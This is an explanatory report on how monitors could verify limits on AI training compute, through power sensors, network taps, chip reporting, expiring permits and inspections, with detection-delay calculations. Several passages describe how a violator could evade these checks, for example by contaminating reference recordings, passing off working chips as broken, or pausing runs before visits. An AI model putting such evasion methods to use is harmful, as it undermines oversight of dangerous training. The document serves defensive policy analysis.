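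The limit fell to 5.9% when the team assumed the strictest conditions, including that monitors could rerun and measure the declared work. That is much better, but may still be too high for a large site. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, the unexplained 5.9% could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two days. Total energy is therefore a poor substitute for knowing which jobs ran, so monitors at a mixed site need a way to check the operator's list of jobs.

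### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's method depends on a recording of permitted work, made on the operator's own chips. He calls a mistake in this recording "loud" if it causes false alarms and "silent" if it causes the monitor to miss training without any sign.

If the recording leaves out a type of permitted work, the mistake is usually easy to notice. When the recording contained only text generation, the monitor was useless because it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle.

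Mistakes that cause no alarms are more dangerous. If the operator secretly trains while the monitor is recording its reference data, the monitor will later classify training as normal. In Kimpson's tests, a small amount of training was sometimes enough. When it made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, detection of one kind of disguised training fell from 100% to zero, and permitted work caused no additional alarms. An accidental gap in the recordings could have the same effect. In one arrangement, the chip's idle state was used in setting the threshold but was missing from the rest of the reference data, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

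The delay then grows from three seconds to however long it takes somebody to test the monitor. Inspectors can test it by running known training on the chip and checking for an alarm. The broken monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of such training, so this test would have exposed it at once. The monitor with the 5% contamination would have passed, because it missed only disguised training and still recognised more than 99% of ordinary training. The test therefore has to include the kind of training a competent violator would run.

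The recording also takes time. A reference recorded over a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days, so Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody trains in the meantime, and return whenever the operator wants to declare a new type of work. A data centre that serves many models and changes them often would be far harder to describe this way than one chip with one small model.

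### Recording everything and checking samples later

A different approach is to record what enters and leaves the computers and later check the operator's account against that record. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes how rival states could do this without revealing secrets to each other.

Network taps on the cables would compute a hash of all the data that passes through them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, but cannot be used to reconstruct the data. The monitors would receive only the hashes. The operator would have to keep the data, or be able to reproduce it exactly, and keep a list of which job each part belonged to.

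Later the monitors would choose some of the fingerprints at random. The operator would feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre, some trusted by one side and some by the other. These computers would check the data against the fingerprints, repeat the declared computation, compare the results and release only a verdict. Missing data would count as a failed check. A result that could not be reproduced would point to a false declaration or a technical fault, and would lead to an investigation.

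The taps work continuously, so the delay depends on how many samples the monitors check. If a share f of the records belongs to forbidden work, n random samples will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the share is 1%, the monitors need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of detection. Collecting them takes a month at 10 samples a day, which is too slow for a 30-day run, and three days at 100 a day. Cankaya envisages automatic screening of millions of jobs a day. At that rate, sampling would add hardly any delay, and the time needed to repeat the computations would matter more.

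The formula assumes that forbidden work appears in the records. Whether it appears there in time depends on where the taps are. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing them on the links between a data centre and the outside world. Training happens almost entirely inside the data centre. Their device is meant to stop the results from getting out, and they acknowledge that it would not directly prevent the training itself. If the first solid evidence is a trained model on its way out, the run will be detected only after it has finished.

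Even the exit would not be completely secure, because some data could still leave the site hidden in a model's normal answers. For a cluster of 200,000 chips serving customers at full capacity, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate a worst case of 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The leak would shrink if the answers were exactly reproducible, and developers have recently made progress towards exact reproducibility.

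To catch a run while it is still going, monitors need evidence from inside the cluster. They could tap the links between the chips, or compare how long the declared jobs should have taken with how long the chips were available. A large gap would be suspicious even if nobody knew what the chips had done in that time. Monitors could use a power meter that recognises training within hours to choose which periods to sample, so power readings and evidence from inside the cluster would work better together than either would alone.

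Because the fingerprints remain valid, monitors can also re-examine old data after they learn of a new disguise. A violator therefore has to evade future methods of analysis as well as present ones. This may deter some violators, but it does not shorten the delay in detecting a run that gets past the first check.

### What exists in late 2026

The current probes work in the laboratory. Kimpson and colleagues used an H200 that the engineering company Amodo Design provides for such research, as did Gargiulo and Kulp, and both groups have published their recordings. Rahman and Tajdari's software runs on ordinary chips, and they tested it on machines with up to eight. Nobody has yet shown that either method works on a cluster of thousands, or against a state that has months to prepare. Kimpson and colleagues say that the protected hardware that would make a chip's own readings trustworthy does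 not yet exist.

The site meter exists only as a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues plan to compare it with measurements from many chips training together, but do not have the hardware.

Network taps and sampled re-computation are further from use as a complete system, though many of the parts are on sale. Banks and stock exchanges already record network traffic in comparable ways. By April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues had simulated their gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, around 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that filter traffic at that speed. Cankaya and Kryś's team expected that a small group would need a few months to build a demonstration model.

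*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed re-computation, physical sensors and related methods. Cankaya aims for a system that states could install within weeks or months of an agreement, for less than a tenth of the cost of the chips it monitors. His draft does not yet settle how to tell a technical fault from cheating.

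## How often must chips report, and how long may they stay silent?

Somebody must install and guard probes and network taps at every site, but with chip reporting, each chip carries its own monitor. Protected software or a small extra processor records what the chip does and signs the record with a secret key to prevent forgery. A report may still miss forbidden training that has been disguised, as the sensors did in the experiments, and the owner can also stop a chip from reporting at all.

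Researchers have proposed four main designs, and each deals differently with silence:

| Design | How it works | When monitors learn of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Live reports | The chip sends a report every few seconds or minutes | Within minutes, if silence counts as an alarm |
| Periodic reports | The chip reports every day, week or month | When the next report arrives or is missed |
| Expiring permits | The chip works only while it holds a valid permit | Possibly never, but a silent chip stops when its permit runs out |
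| Stored records | The chip keeps a log on site | When somebody reads the log |

A system can mix these designs. In one version of Shavit's proposed scheme (*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, 2023), a chip sends each record to the monitors' server and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges it.

### From the last good report to discovery

A violator who intends to go silent does best to start training just after a clean report. Nobody misses anything until the next report is due. Then the grace period runs, and after that somebody has to find out why the chips are silent:

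worst-case delay = reporting interval + grace period + follow-up time

Suppose chips report weekly, have 14 days of grace after a missed report, and inspectors need five days to follow up. Detection could then take up to 26 days. During the grace period, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a tenth of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. In the full 26 days they could perform 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 18% of that run. These rules could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since the same chips would reach it in seven hours.

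Monitors can instead start from the training limit L and decide what share q of it they are prepared to miss. At 40% utilisation one H100 performs 3.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so for N silent chips:

longest grace period = q × L ÷ (N × 3.46 × 10¹⁹) − reporting interval − follow-up time

With q set at one half, the three delays together must not exceed these times:

| Training limit | 1,000 silent H100s | 10,000 silent H100s | 100,000 silent H100s |
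|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 14.5 days | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years | 145 days | 14.5 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |

Weekly reports and a five-day follow-up together take 12 days. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that leaves a grace period of two and a half days if 1,000 chips stop reporting, and none if 10,000 do. For 10,000 chips, the monitors would need more frequent reports and inspectors who can arrive within hours.

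### Why chips fall silent innocently

The simplest rule would allow no grace period, but chips break, servers need maintenance and network connections fail. Some military or commercial sites also keep their computers off the internet for security.

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 gives an idea of how often hardware fails. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about eight a day. At the same rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day. Suppose, for illustration, that each interruption silences a server with eight chips and repairs take three days on average, with a few taking much longer. About 1,100 chips, or 1% of the fleet, would then be silent at any moment.

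| Grace period | Servers that outlast it each day |
|---|---|
| None | 47 |
| 1 day | 34 |
| 3 days | 17 |
| 7 days | 5 |
| 14 days | about one every two days |

The table assumes that repair times follow an exponential distribution, so a server that has been silent for a week is no closer to being repaired than one that failed this morning. A few inspectors could follow up the alarms that remain after seven days. With a one-day grace period, they would have to follow up 34 servers every day, although many might be in the same building.

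Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and interruptions to training are an imperfect measure of silence. A software crash can stop training while every chip keeps reporting, but the count leaves out planned maintenance and failures of the site's outside connection, which could silence all 100,000 chips at once. Newer figures have the same weakness. LongCat-Flash's 98.48% availability means about 11 hours lost in a 30-day run, but it is weak evidence of how long any one chip was unreachable.

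### Hiding among the broken chips

A violator could pass off working chips as broken. In this example, 1,100 chips would be silent anyway, and that many working chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 25 days. The violator could avoid triggering an alarm under a 14-day grace period by bringing one group of chips back online after 13 days and continuing the run on another group from the latest checkpoint.

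Monitors can guard against this by limiting the silence of the whole fleet. Half of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 14,500 chip-days (one chip-day is one H100 working for one day). Monitors could treat that as the fleet's allowance and investigate once unexplained silence uses it up, no matter how the operator spreads the silence across chips. But in a fleet of 100,000 chips with 1% silent from ordinary failures, those failures alone would use up the allowance every 13 days. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the allowance would be a hundred times larger and would last more than three years.

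A jump in the failure rate can also reveal false reports. If 47 servers normally fail each day, random variation will rarely take the count above 70, so falsely reporting another 47 failures would stand out within a day or two. An operator who exaggerates failures from the beginning avoids this, because the monitors never learn the true rate.

If a chip keeps a protected record, that record could also show what the chip did while it was silent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, that could confirm the chip had been idle or offline. Rotating the chips would then fail to hide a training run, because each returning group would carry evidence of what it had done. Chips that never return would still need a physical check, so operators would have to keep broken hardware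 until someone had examined it.

### Snapshots for inspectors to read later

Shavit's scheme also works at sites with no outside connection. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The operator keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it in memory that only the built-in software can write to. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy.

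For every hash, the operator must later supply a training transcript containing the settings, saved checkpoints, and the data in the order it was used. A computer that both sides trust reruns parts of the training to check whether they produce the recorded weights. Because these weights depend on everything earlier in the run, a snapshot from a single chip can be enough to expose the violation.

Inspectors therefore need to examine only some of the chips. Suppose a run lasts T days and uses a share u of all the chips, and each chip saves f snapshots a day on average. The chance that s randomly chosen chips include at least one with a snapshot of the run is

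1 − (1 − u × (1 − e^(−fT)))ˢ

Shavit uses f = 0.1, or one snapshot every ten days. If 1,000 out of 100,000 chips train for 30 days, u is 1% and each of the 1,000 has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot. Examining about 240 chips at the end of the month then gives a 90% chance of detecting the run. Shavit finds that training on fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors visit more times during the longer run.

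The number of inspections needed depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run. For a stock of 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) requires about 24,000 chip inspections a year, while a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires 60. Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, assuming a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors.

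The scheme's main weakness is slow detection. Shavit aims to detect a run within one monitoring period after it ends, or within two if the run's dates line up poorly with the monitoring schedule. With monthly monitoring, the scheme might not detect a 30-day run until 60 to 90 days after it started, by which time the violator would have had the finished weights for at least a month.

Spreading the inspections over the month makes earlier detection possible. If inspectors examine eight chips a day in the example above, they have a 25% chance of finding a snapshot by day 10, 60% by day 20 and 81% by day 30. The end-of-month check has a better chance overall, but it can't find anything until the run is over.

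An early snapshot may still prove little, because if small training runs are legal, the operator can claim it came from a run that stopped below the limit. For this reason, the sampling numbers guarantee detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. Shavit suggests that monitors who want to catch a run before it crosses the limit should set their target at a fraction of the limit and sample continuously. Halving the target roughly doubles the number of inspections needed.

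In 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt, which leaves another gap in the scheme. The sensor experiments of 2026 suggest that monitors could now detect training on exempt chips, at least when it is undisguised.

### Permits that expire

A chip with an expiring permit eventually stops if it loses contact, even if nobody notices. Aarne and colleagues, writing for the American think tank CNAS (2024), call such a permit an operating licence. Kulp and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism the same year and called it offline licensing. Petrie and colleagues argue that refusing to renew a permit is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, but gains nothing by blocking a renewal,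 because the chip stops when its permit expires.

A permit can last for a fixed time or a fixed amount of computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example that a chip might have to install an update every three months to keep working. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 60% of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The interval is adjustable, and an agreement on training would need a much shorter one.

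*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes permits for a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows down. This suits a training limit better, because monitors can decide how much computation they are prepared to miss and divide it among the chips. If they are prepared to miss half of 10²⁴ FLOP across 100,000 chips, each permit would cover 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a busy H100 uses up in three and a half hours.

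A chip that stores spare permits can stay silent for longer than one permit lasts. The design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) ideally lets a chip store several permits, so that it does not stop whenever a new one arrives late. When one permit runs out, the chip loads the next. Ten stored permits of three and a half hours each give the chip a grace period of about a day and a half, so the limit on silence has to apply to their combined length.

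The shortest permits are "continue" messages, which chips must keep receiving or they stop within minutes. A violator would gain almost no time by cutting the connection, but every network failure would also interrupt honest work, and whoever sends the messages could shut down another country's data centres at will. To reduce these problems, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips without a permit could fall back to a basic set of allowed uses, such as running an approved model, and that a permit from any one of several governments could be enough.

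In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, rival powers install devices that enforce training pauses in each other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

None of these permits reveals what a chip does while the permit is valid. An operator could use a permit issued for inference to train a model and then request another permit. Renewal helps with detection only if the monitors first check what the chip did under the previous permit, for example by reading its stored record. Without such a check, permits limit how much a silent chip can compute, but a violator who stays in contact can train indefinitely.

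### Checking where chips are

Monitors may also want to know whether a chip is still at its declared site. A trusted server can check by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive faster than light allows.

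Petrie and colleagues expect that such checks will usually identify only the country a chip is in. That is enough to catch chips being smuggled abroad, but not chips being moved to a hidden site in the next town. A trusted server inside or next to the declared data centre would locate the chip much more precisely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the check also depends on the chip's secret key. Someone who extracts the key could have another device answer in the chip's place.

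Moving thousands of chips takes days, so checking their location daily would add little to the detection delay. A stolen chip that stops replying is a bigger problem, because it looks the same as a broken one and gets the same grace period.

Chips that monitors never registered do not appear in these checks. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had a million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two days, but 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than two and a half years. The project calculates that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with its hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten treats that period as a deadline for the agreement to achieve its aims and ranks the hidden chips as the second-biggest risk of moving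 too slowly.

### Required reporting in late 2026

No agreement yet requires chips to report on training, and the rules closest to adoption are about smuggling. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that estimates a chip's location from how long its replies take to reach Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, so a chip that does not report is not suspicious.

The US Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, held a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In July, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office,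 reported that the Senate was expected to add the bill to its annual defence legislation, but that much about that legislation's fate was still uncertain.

An amendment from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to introduce the requirement, so a law passed at the end of 2026 might not take effect until late 2027. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would let exporters choose among "periodic" audits, "periodic" certifications and location checks through a trusted server. "Periodic" could mean every day or every year. The research proposals are hardly more definite, since Shavit's 30 days and the three months in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* are both examples.

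Even if chips reported their location often, the government might not learn of a problem quickly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, stresses that companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The government would therefore follow up only after a company had noticed that a chip had stopped reporting, looked into it and decided that the silence was suspicious.

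## Can inspectors catch a run that can be paused before they arrive?

A missing chip report or an odd sensor reading often leads to an inspection. Inspectors can also visit sites that have neither protected chips nor sensors, so visits are probably the method states could adopt soonest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Barnett and colleagues, who see no technological hurdle to periodic inspections of data centres, but argues that inspections take a lot of labour and leave sites unwatched between visits.

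Inspectors may visit on a schedule the operator knows or at random times. They also have to decide how much notice to give before each visit. A random visit announced a week ahead still gives the operator a week to prepare.

### How many visits a run requires

Suppose inspectors come at random times, on average r times a year, and each visit during a covert run has a chance p of revealing it. If the run lasts T years, the chance of detecting it before it ends is

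1 − e^(−r × p × T)

The table uses p = 80%. For the fixed schedule, it assumes evenly spaced visits and a violator who starts training just after inspectors leave. It also assumes that the run cannot pause and that inspectors can recognise it only while it is going on.

| Visits a year | 90-day run, fixed dates | 90-day run, random dates | 30-day run, fixed dates | 30-day run, random dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
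| 4 | 0% | 55% | 0% | 23% |
| 12 | 96% | 91% | 0% | 55% |
| 15 | 99% | 95% | 80% | 63% |
| 46 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99% | 95% |

Inspections on a fixed schedule miss a run that fits between two visits, and a 90-day run just fits between quarterly ones. When visits are much closer together than that, a fixed schedule does slightly better than random visits, because random visits sometimes leave a long gap by chance. The advantage of random visits is that no start date guarantees the run will fall between them.

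Detection may still come late in the run. If inspectors make r visits a year and each visit has a probability p of detecting the run, the average wait for detection is 1/(r × p) years. With p = 0.8, that is 114 days at four visits a year and 38 days at twelve.

Only the product of frequency and thoroughness matters in the formula, so twelve visits with an 80% chance of detection each are as effective as 24 with a 40% chance. Reaching even 80% can require many checks. To protect trade secrets, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. If an operator had tampered with 1% of the racks, inspectors would need to check about 160 racks for an 80% chance of finding one that had been tampered with.

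Nuclear inspectors visit much less often than these figures require. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). That is an average of about 2.3 per facility a year. With p still at 80%, random visits at this rate would catch a little over a third of 90-day runs and about one in seven 30-day runs.

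### What a pause leaves behind

An operator who expects inspectors can pause a training run and resume it from a checkpoint after they leave. The inspectors then find no training in progress, and p becomes the chance that they recognise that training took place before they arrived.

They have four main kinds of evidence to look for:

- **Stored files.** The run cannot resume without a checkpoint, so one must exist somewhere. But a terabyte or so of weights is a tiny part of a large data centre's storage. Inspectors who find weights also have to show that they came from forbidden training.
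- **Logs.** Ordinary logs belong to the operator, who can edit them. A protected record on the chip is much better evidence, because the chip made it before anyone announced the visit.
- **Power records.** A meter that the operator does not control shows how hard the site was working last week. At a site with permitted work, inspectors also need to know which jobs used the power.
- **Idle chips.** Ten thousand H100-equivalents cost roughly $310 million at 2025 prices. If they stand idle, inspectors can ask what the operator bought them for and what they were doing before the visit.

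How much of this evidence remains depends partly on the length of notice. Files and ordinary logs are more likely to survive if the notice is two hours rather than five days. Meter readings and protected logs should survive in either case.

The next table shows how many random visits a year inspectors would need for a 95% chance of detection if pausing reduced p:

| Chance that one visit reveals the run | 90-day run | 30-day run |
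|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 46 |
| 50% | 24 | 73 |
| 20% | 61 | 182 |
| 5% | 243 | 729 |

If each visit has a 5% chance of detecting the run, a 30-day run would require two visits a day, so inspectors would in practice have to live at the site. These numbers hold only if each visit is an independent chance to catch the run. If inspectors have no way to recognise a paused run, they will probably miss it on every visit.

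Pauses can themselves become evidence if a meter keeps recording between visits. Suppose a site's power use drops sharply on one ordinary day in twenty. A drop just after a visit is announced could easily be a coincidence, but the chance of coincidental drops after three announcements in a row is only about one in 8,000. The pattern would give inspectors a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove a hidden run on its own, because the operator might have an innocent explanation, such as a rule that staff shut down confidential work before outsiders enter.

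Pausing also delays the violator's run. If every visit stops the run for three days, 12 visits a year lengthen a 90-day run to about 100 days, and 46 visits lengthen it to about 145. Even inspections that find nothing can therefore give other detection methods more time to find the run.

### How much notice treaties allow

Arms control treaties give states anything from a couple of hours to several days to prepare.

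| Agreement | Minimum notice | Further steps |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or 2 hours for a place on a site that inspectors are already visiting | In exceptional cases, the 2 hours may be shorter |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before inspectors enter the country | The state may take up to 108 more hours to let them into the site |
| New START | 32 hours before inspectors enter the country | Inspectors name the base after they arrive |
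| INF Treaty | 16 hours before inspectors enter the country | Inspectors name the site 4 to 24 hours after arrival, and the host must get them there within 9 hours |

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA access to more than the places where a state has declared nuclear material. A challenge inspection is one that a member state demands because it suspects another of cheating. New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles.

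An operator can stop a training run within minutes, so none of these periods is short enough for inspectors to catch it still running. Short notice is useful mainly because it limits the time for removing evidence, so the time between naming a site and entering it matters more than the time between the first announcement and the inspectors' arrival in the country. Under the INF Treaty, a state could know for two days that inspectors were coming, but after learning which site they had chosen, it had at most nine hours before they arrived there.

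A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention could take five days from notice to entry. In that time, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A violator could therefore receive the notice, start a run that exceeds the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and finish it before the inspectors got in.

The INF Treaty also required the host to restrict movements at a site within an hour of inspectors naming it. An AI agreement could similarly forbid operators from deleting files or removing equipment once they receive notice. Inspectors would need a way to check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes jointly monitored fences and gates, with cameras that watch the chips, and estimates that states could have them ready in less than two years. These measures would reveal someone carrying out a server, but detecting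 a file sent over the network would require a network monitor.

Even short-notice visits need better tools than inspectors have now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Brundage and colleagues' scheme of four assurance levels for AI audits. The highest level combines short-notice inspections with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, and Brundage and colleagues do not yet consider it technically or organisationally feasible.

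### What inspection games show about timing

Mathematicians have treated the timing of inspections as a game since at least 1962, when Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation. An inspector chooses when to visit and a violator chooses when to cheat. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) applies a version of this game to European nuclear sites. In that version, the violator wants to delay detection for as long as possible and the inspector wants to shorten the delay. The solution is a pair of strategies, one for each side, such that neither side can do better by changing only its own.

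Take one surprise visit in a year that ends with a complete check of the site. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that:

- the violator will definitely cheat, and chooses the starting date at the beginning of the year without reacting to the visit
- both the visit and the final check detect any violation that has begun
- the violation stays detectable from its first day until the final check.

If the violator knew that the visit would take place in the middle of the year, cheating could go on for six months before or after it. A random date cuts the average delay to 12/e ≈ 4.4 months. To choose the date, the inspector draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and visits on day

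365 × (1 − e^(−u))

The visit then falls no later than day 231, because the final check is already close enough to deter a violator who starts after that. The average delay before detection is 134 days for every earlier starting date, so the violator gains nothing by choosing one date over another. A second surprise visit cuts the average to 2.6 months. Diamond's 1982 paper *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* showed that one random number is enough to set the dates of several visits.

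Surprise helps in this game because the violator has to commit to a date. But an operator who sees the inspectors leave can start cheating the same day. When Avenhaus and Krieger allow for this, the average delay rises to six months with one visit and four months with two. Evenly spaced visits that everyone knows about would do just as well, so they conclude that the inspector might as well announce them. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) found that the inspector also gains nothing by choosing the dates as the year goes on. Avenhaus and Canty had already studied this kind of step-by-step game in *Playing for time* (2005), with inspectors who might miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

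Data centre operators would know when inspectors had visited, so the six-month result fits them better than the 4.4-month one. But that result depends on violations leaving lasting evidence. At a store for spent nuclear fuel, inspectors check the seals on the casks, and a broken seal is still broken at the next visit. A paused run leaves no evidence as dependable as that unless a protected log or meter has recorded it. The advice to announce visits does not carry over either, because an operator who can hide a run in time could use the announced date to do so, while the nuclear violator could not hide a broken seal.

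Detection takes considerably longer when visits can miss the violation. With one surprise visit a year and a violator who does not react to it, the average delay is 12 × e^(−p) months, where p is the chance that the visit reveals the violation. The delay is 5.4 months if that chance is 80%, and 9.8 months if a pause reduces it to 20%. Both delays are longer than a 120-day run.

Minimising the average delay may also be the wrong goal. If a run takes 90 days, detecting it after 100 days is too late to stop it, and detecting it after 200 is hardly worse. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, by Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), deals with games in which inspectors must detect a violation within a "critical time". Inspections deter a potential violator who expects to gain less from cheating than from complying.

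Unpredictable inspections are more valuable when there is such a deadline. Suppose a run takes exactly one quarter, and inspectors make one perfect check a year, at the end of a quarter. If the violator knows which quarter they will check, the chance of detection is zero. If the inspectors choose the quarter at random and the violator has to choose when to run in advance, the chance is 25%. But a violator who can wait until the check is over faces no further risk that year.

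The problem in this example is the quota of one visit, because the violator knows the danger has passed once inspectors have come. Visits at random times with a constant average rate, like those in the formula for 90-day and 30-day runs, avoid this problem because the chance of a visit tomorrow is the same whether the last one was yesterday or six months ago. Inspectors would then have to accept making many more visits in some years than in others.

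Random inspections are not always best. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) studies an employer who makes costly inspections to see whether a worker is shirking. Periodic inspections work best if the worker's effort mainly brings a breakthrough sooner, and random inspections work best if it mainly delays a breakdown. A ban on dangerous training looks more like the second case, since the states that obey it are trying to prevent a disaster. However, the model does not include a violator who can hide the evidence before a visit.

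### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA bases its own deadlines on how long a state would need to make a weapon. It starts from the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. The IAEA then estimates the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

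| Starting material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | one month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | one year |

These estimates assume that the state has already built all the facilities it needs, tested the processes with substitute materials, and assembled the non-nuclear parts. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. According to the IAEA guidance quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. The agency may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has concluded there are no undeclared nuclear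 materials or activities.

The one-month goal for metal fits the estimated conversion time poorly, because a state that can convert metal in ten days could finish three weeks before the deadline. The goals for irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium fit better, because each equals the longest estimated conversion time for that material.

For AI, the equivalent of the conversion time is how long a site's chips would take to cross the training limit. The table gives this time at 40% utilisation, along with the number of random visits a year needed to detect such a run with 95% probability, again with p = 80%.

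| H100s at the site | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days, 47 visits | 8 years, one visit every two years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days, 472 visits | 289 days, 5 visits |
| 100,000 | 7 hours, about 4,700 visits | 29 days, 47 visits |

Whether occasional visits can work depends on the limit and the size of the site. With a high limit, it could be enough for inspectors to visit a site of 10,000 chips about as often as the IAEA visits some nuclear facilities. With the low limit in the draft treaty, they would have to be there almost all the time. A violator who starts from a released checkpoint needs even less time to finish a run, just as a state can build a bomb sooner if it starts from purified plutonium.

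European practice shows that surprise visits can be rare when other safeguards cover the time between them. Under the arrangement that Avenhaus and Krieger describe, Germany's 16 stores for spent fuel would receive a total of four unannounced IAEA visits a year. Each store would have about a 21% chance of receiving at least one that year. But European inspectors also come every three months, cameras monitor the casks, and converting spent fuel takes months. Inspectors at a data centre with no meters or protected logs would have none of these advantages.

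### Inspectors who stay

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, rather than relying on occasional visits. It would reduce inspections only once tamper-resistant controls on the chips could do some of the inspectors' work. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training uses only approved methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

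There is a precedent for stationing inspectors permanently at a site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, for 13 years under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left. They could do this because a missile has to leave through a gate. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could likewise count the chips that enter and leave, but to tell what the chips inside were computing, they would need power meters, network taps or protected logs that the operator cannot switch off.

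Scher and colleagues instead use challenge inspections to help find undeclared chips, and pausing a run gives a violator much less protection against that. The draft bans large unmonitored stocks of chips, so a hidden hall would be a violation even if every chip in it were idle. Moving the chips takes days, rather than the minutes needed to stop a run, so notice periods like those of the INF Treaty might be short enough. The inspectors must first know which building to ask for, and the state must let them in.

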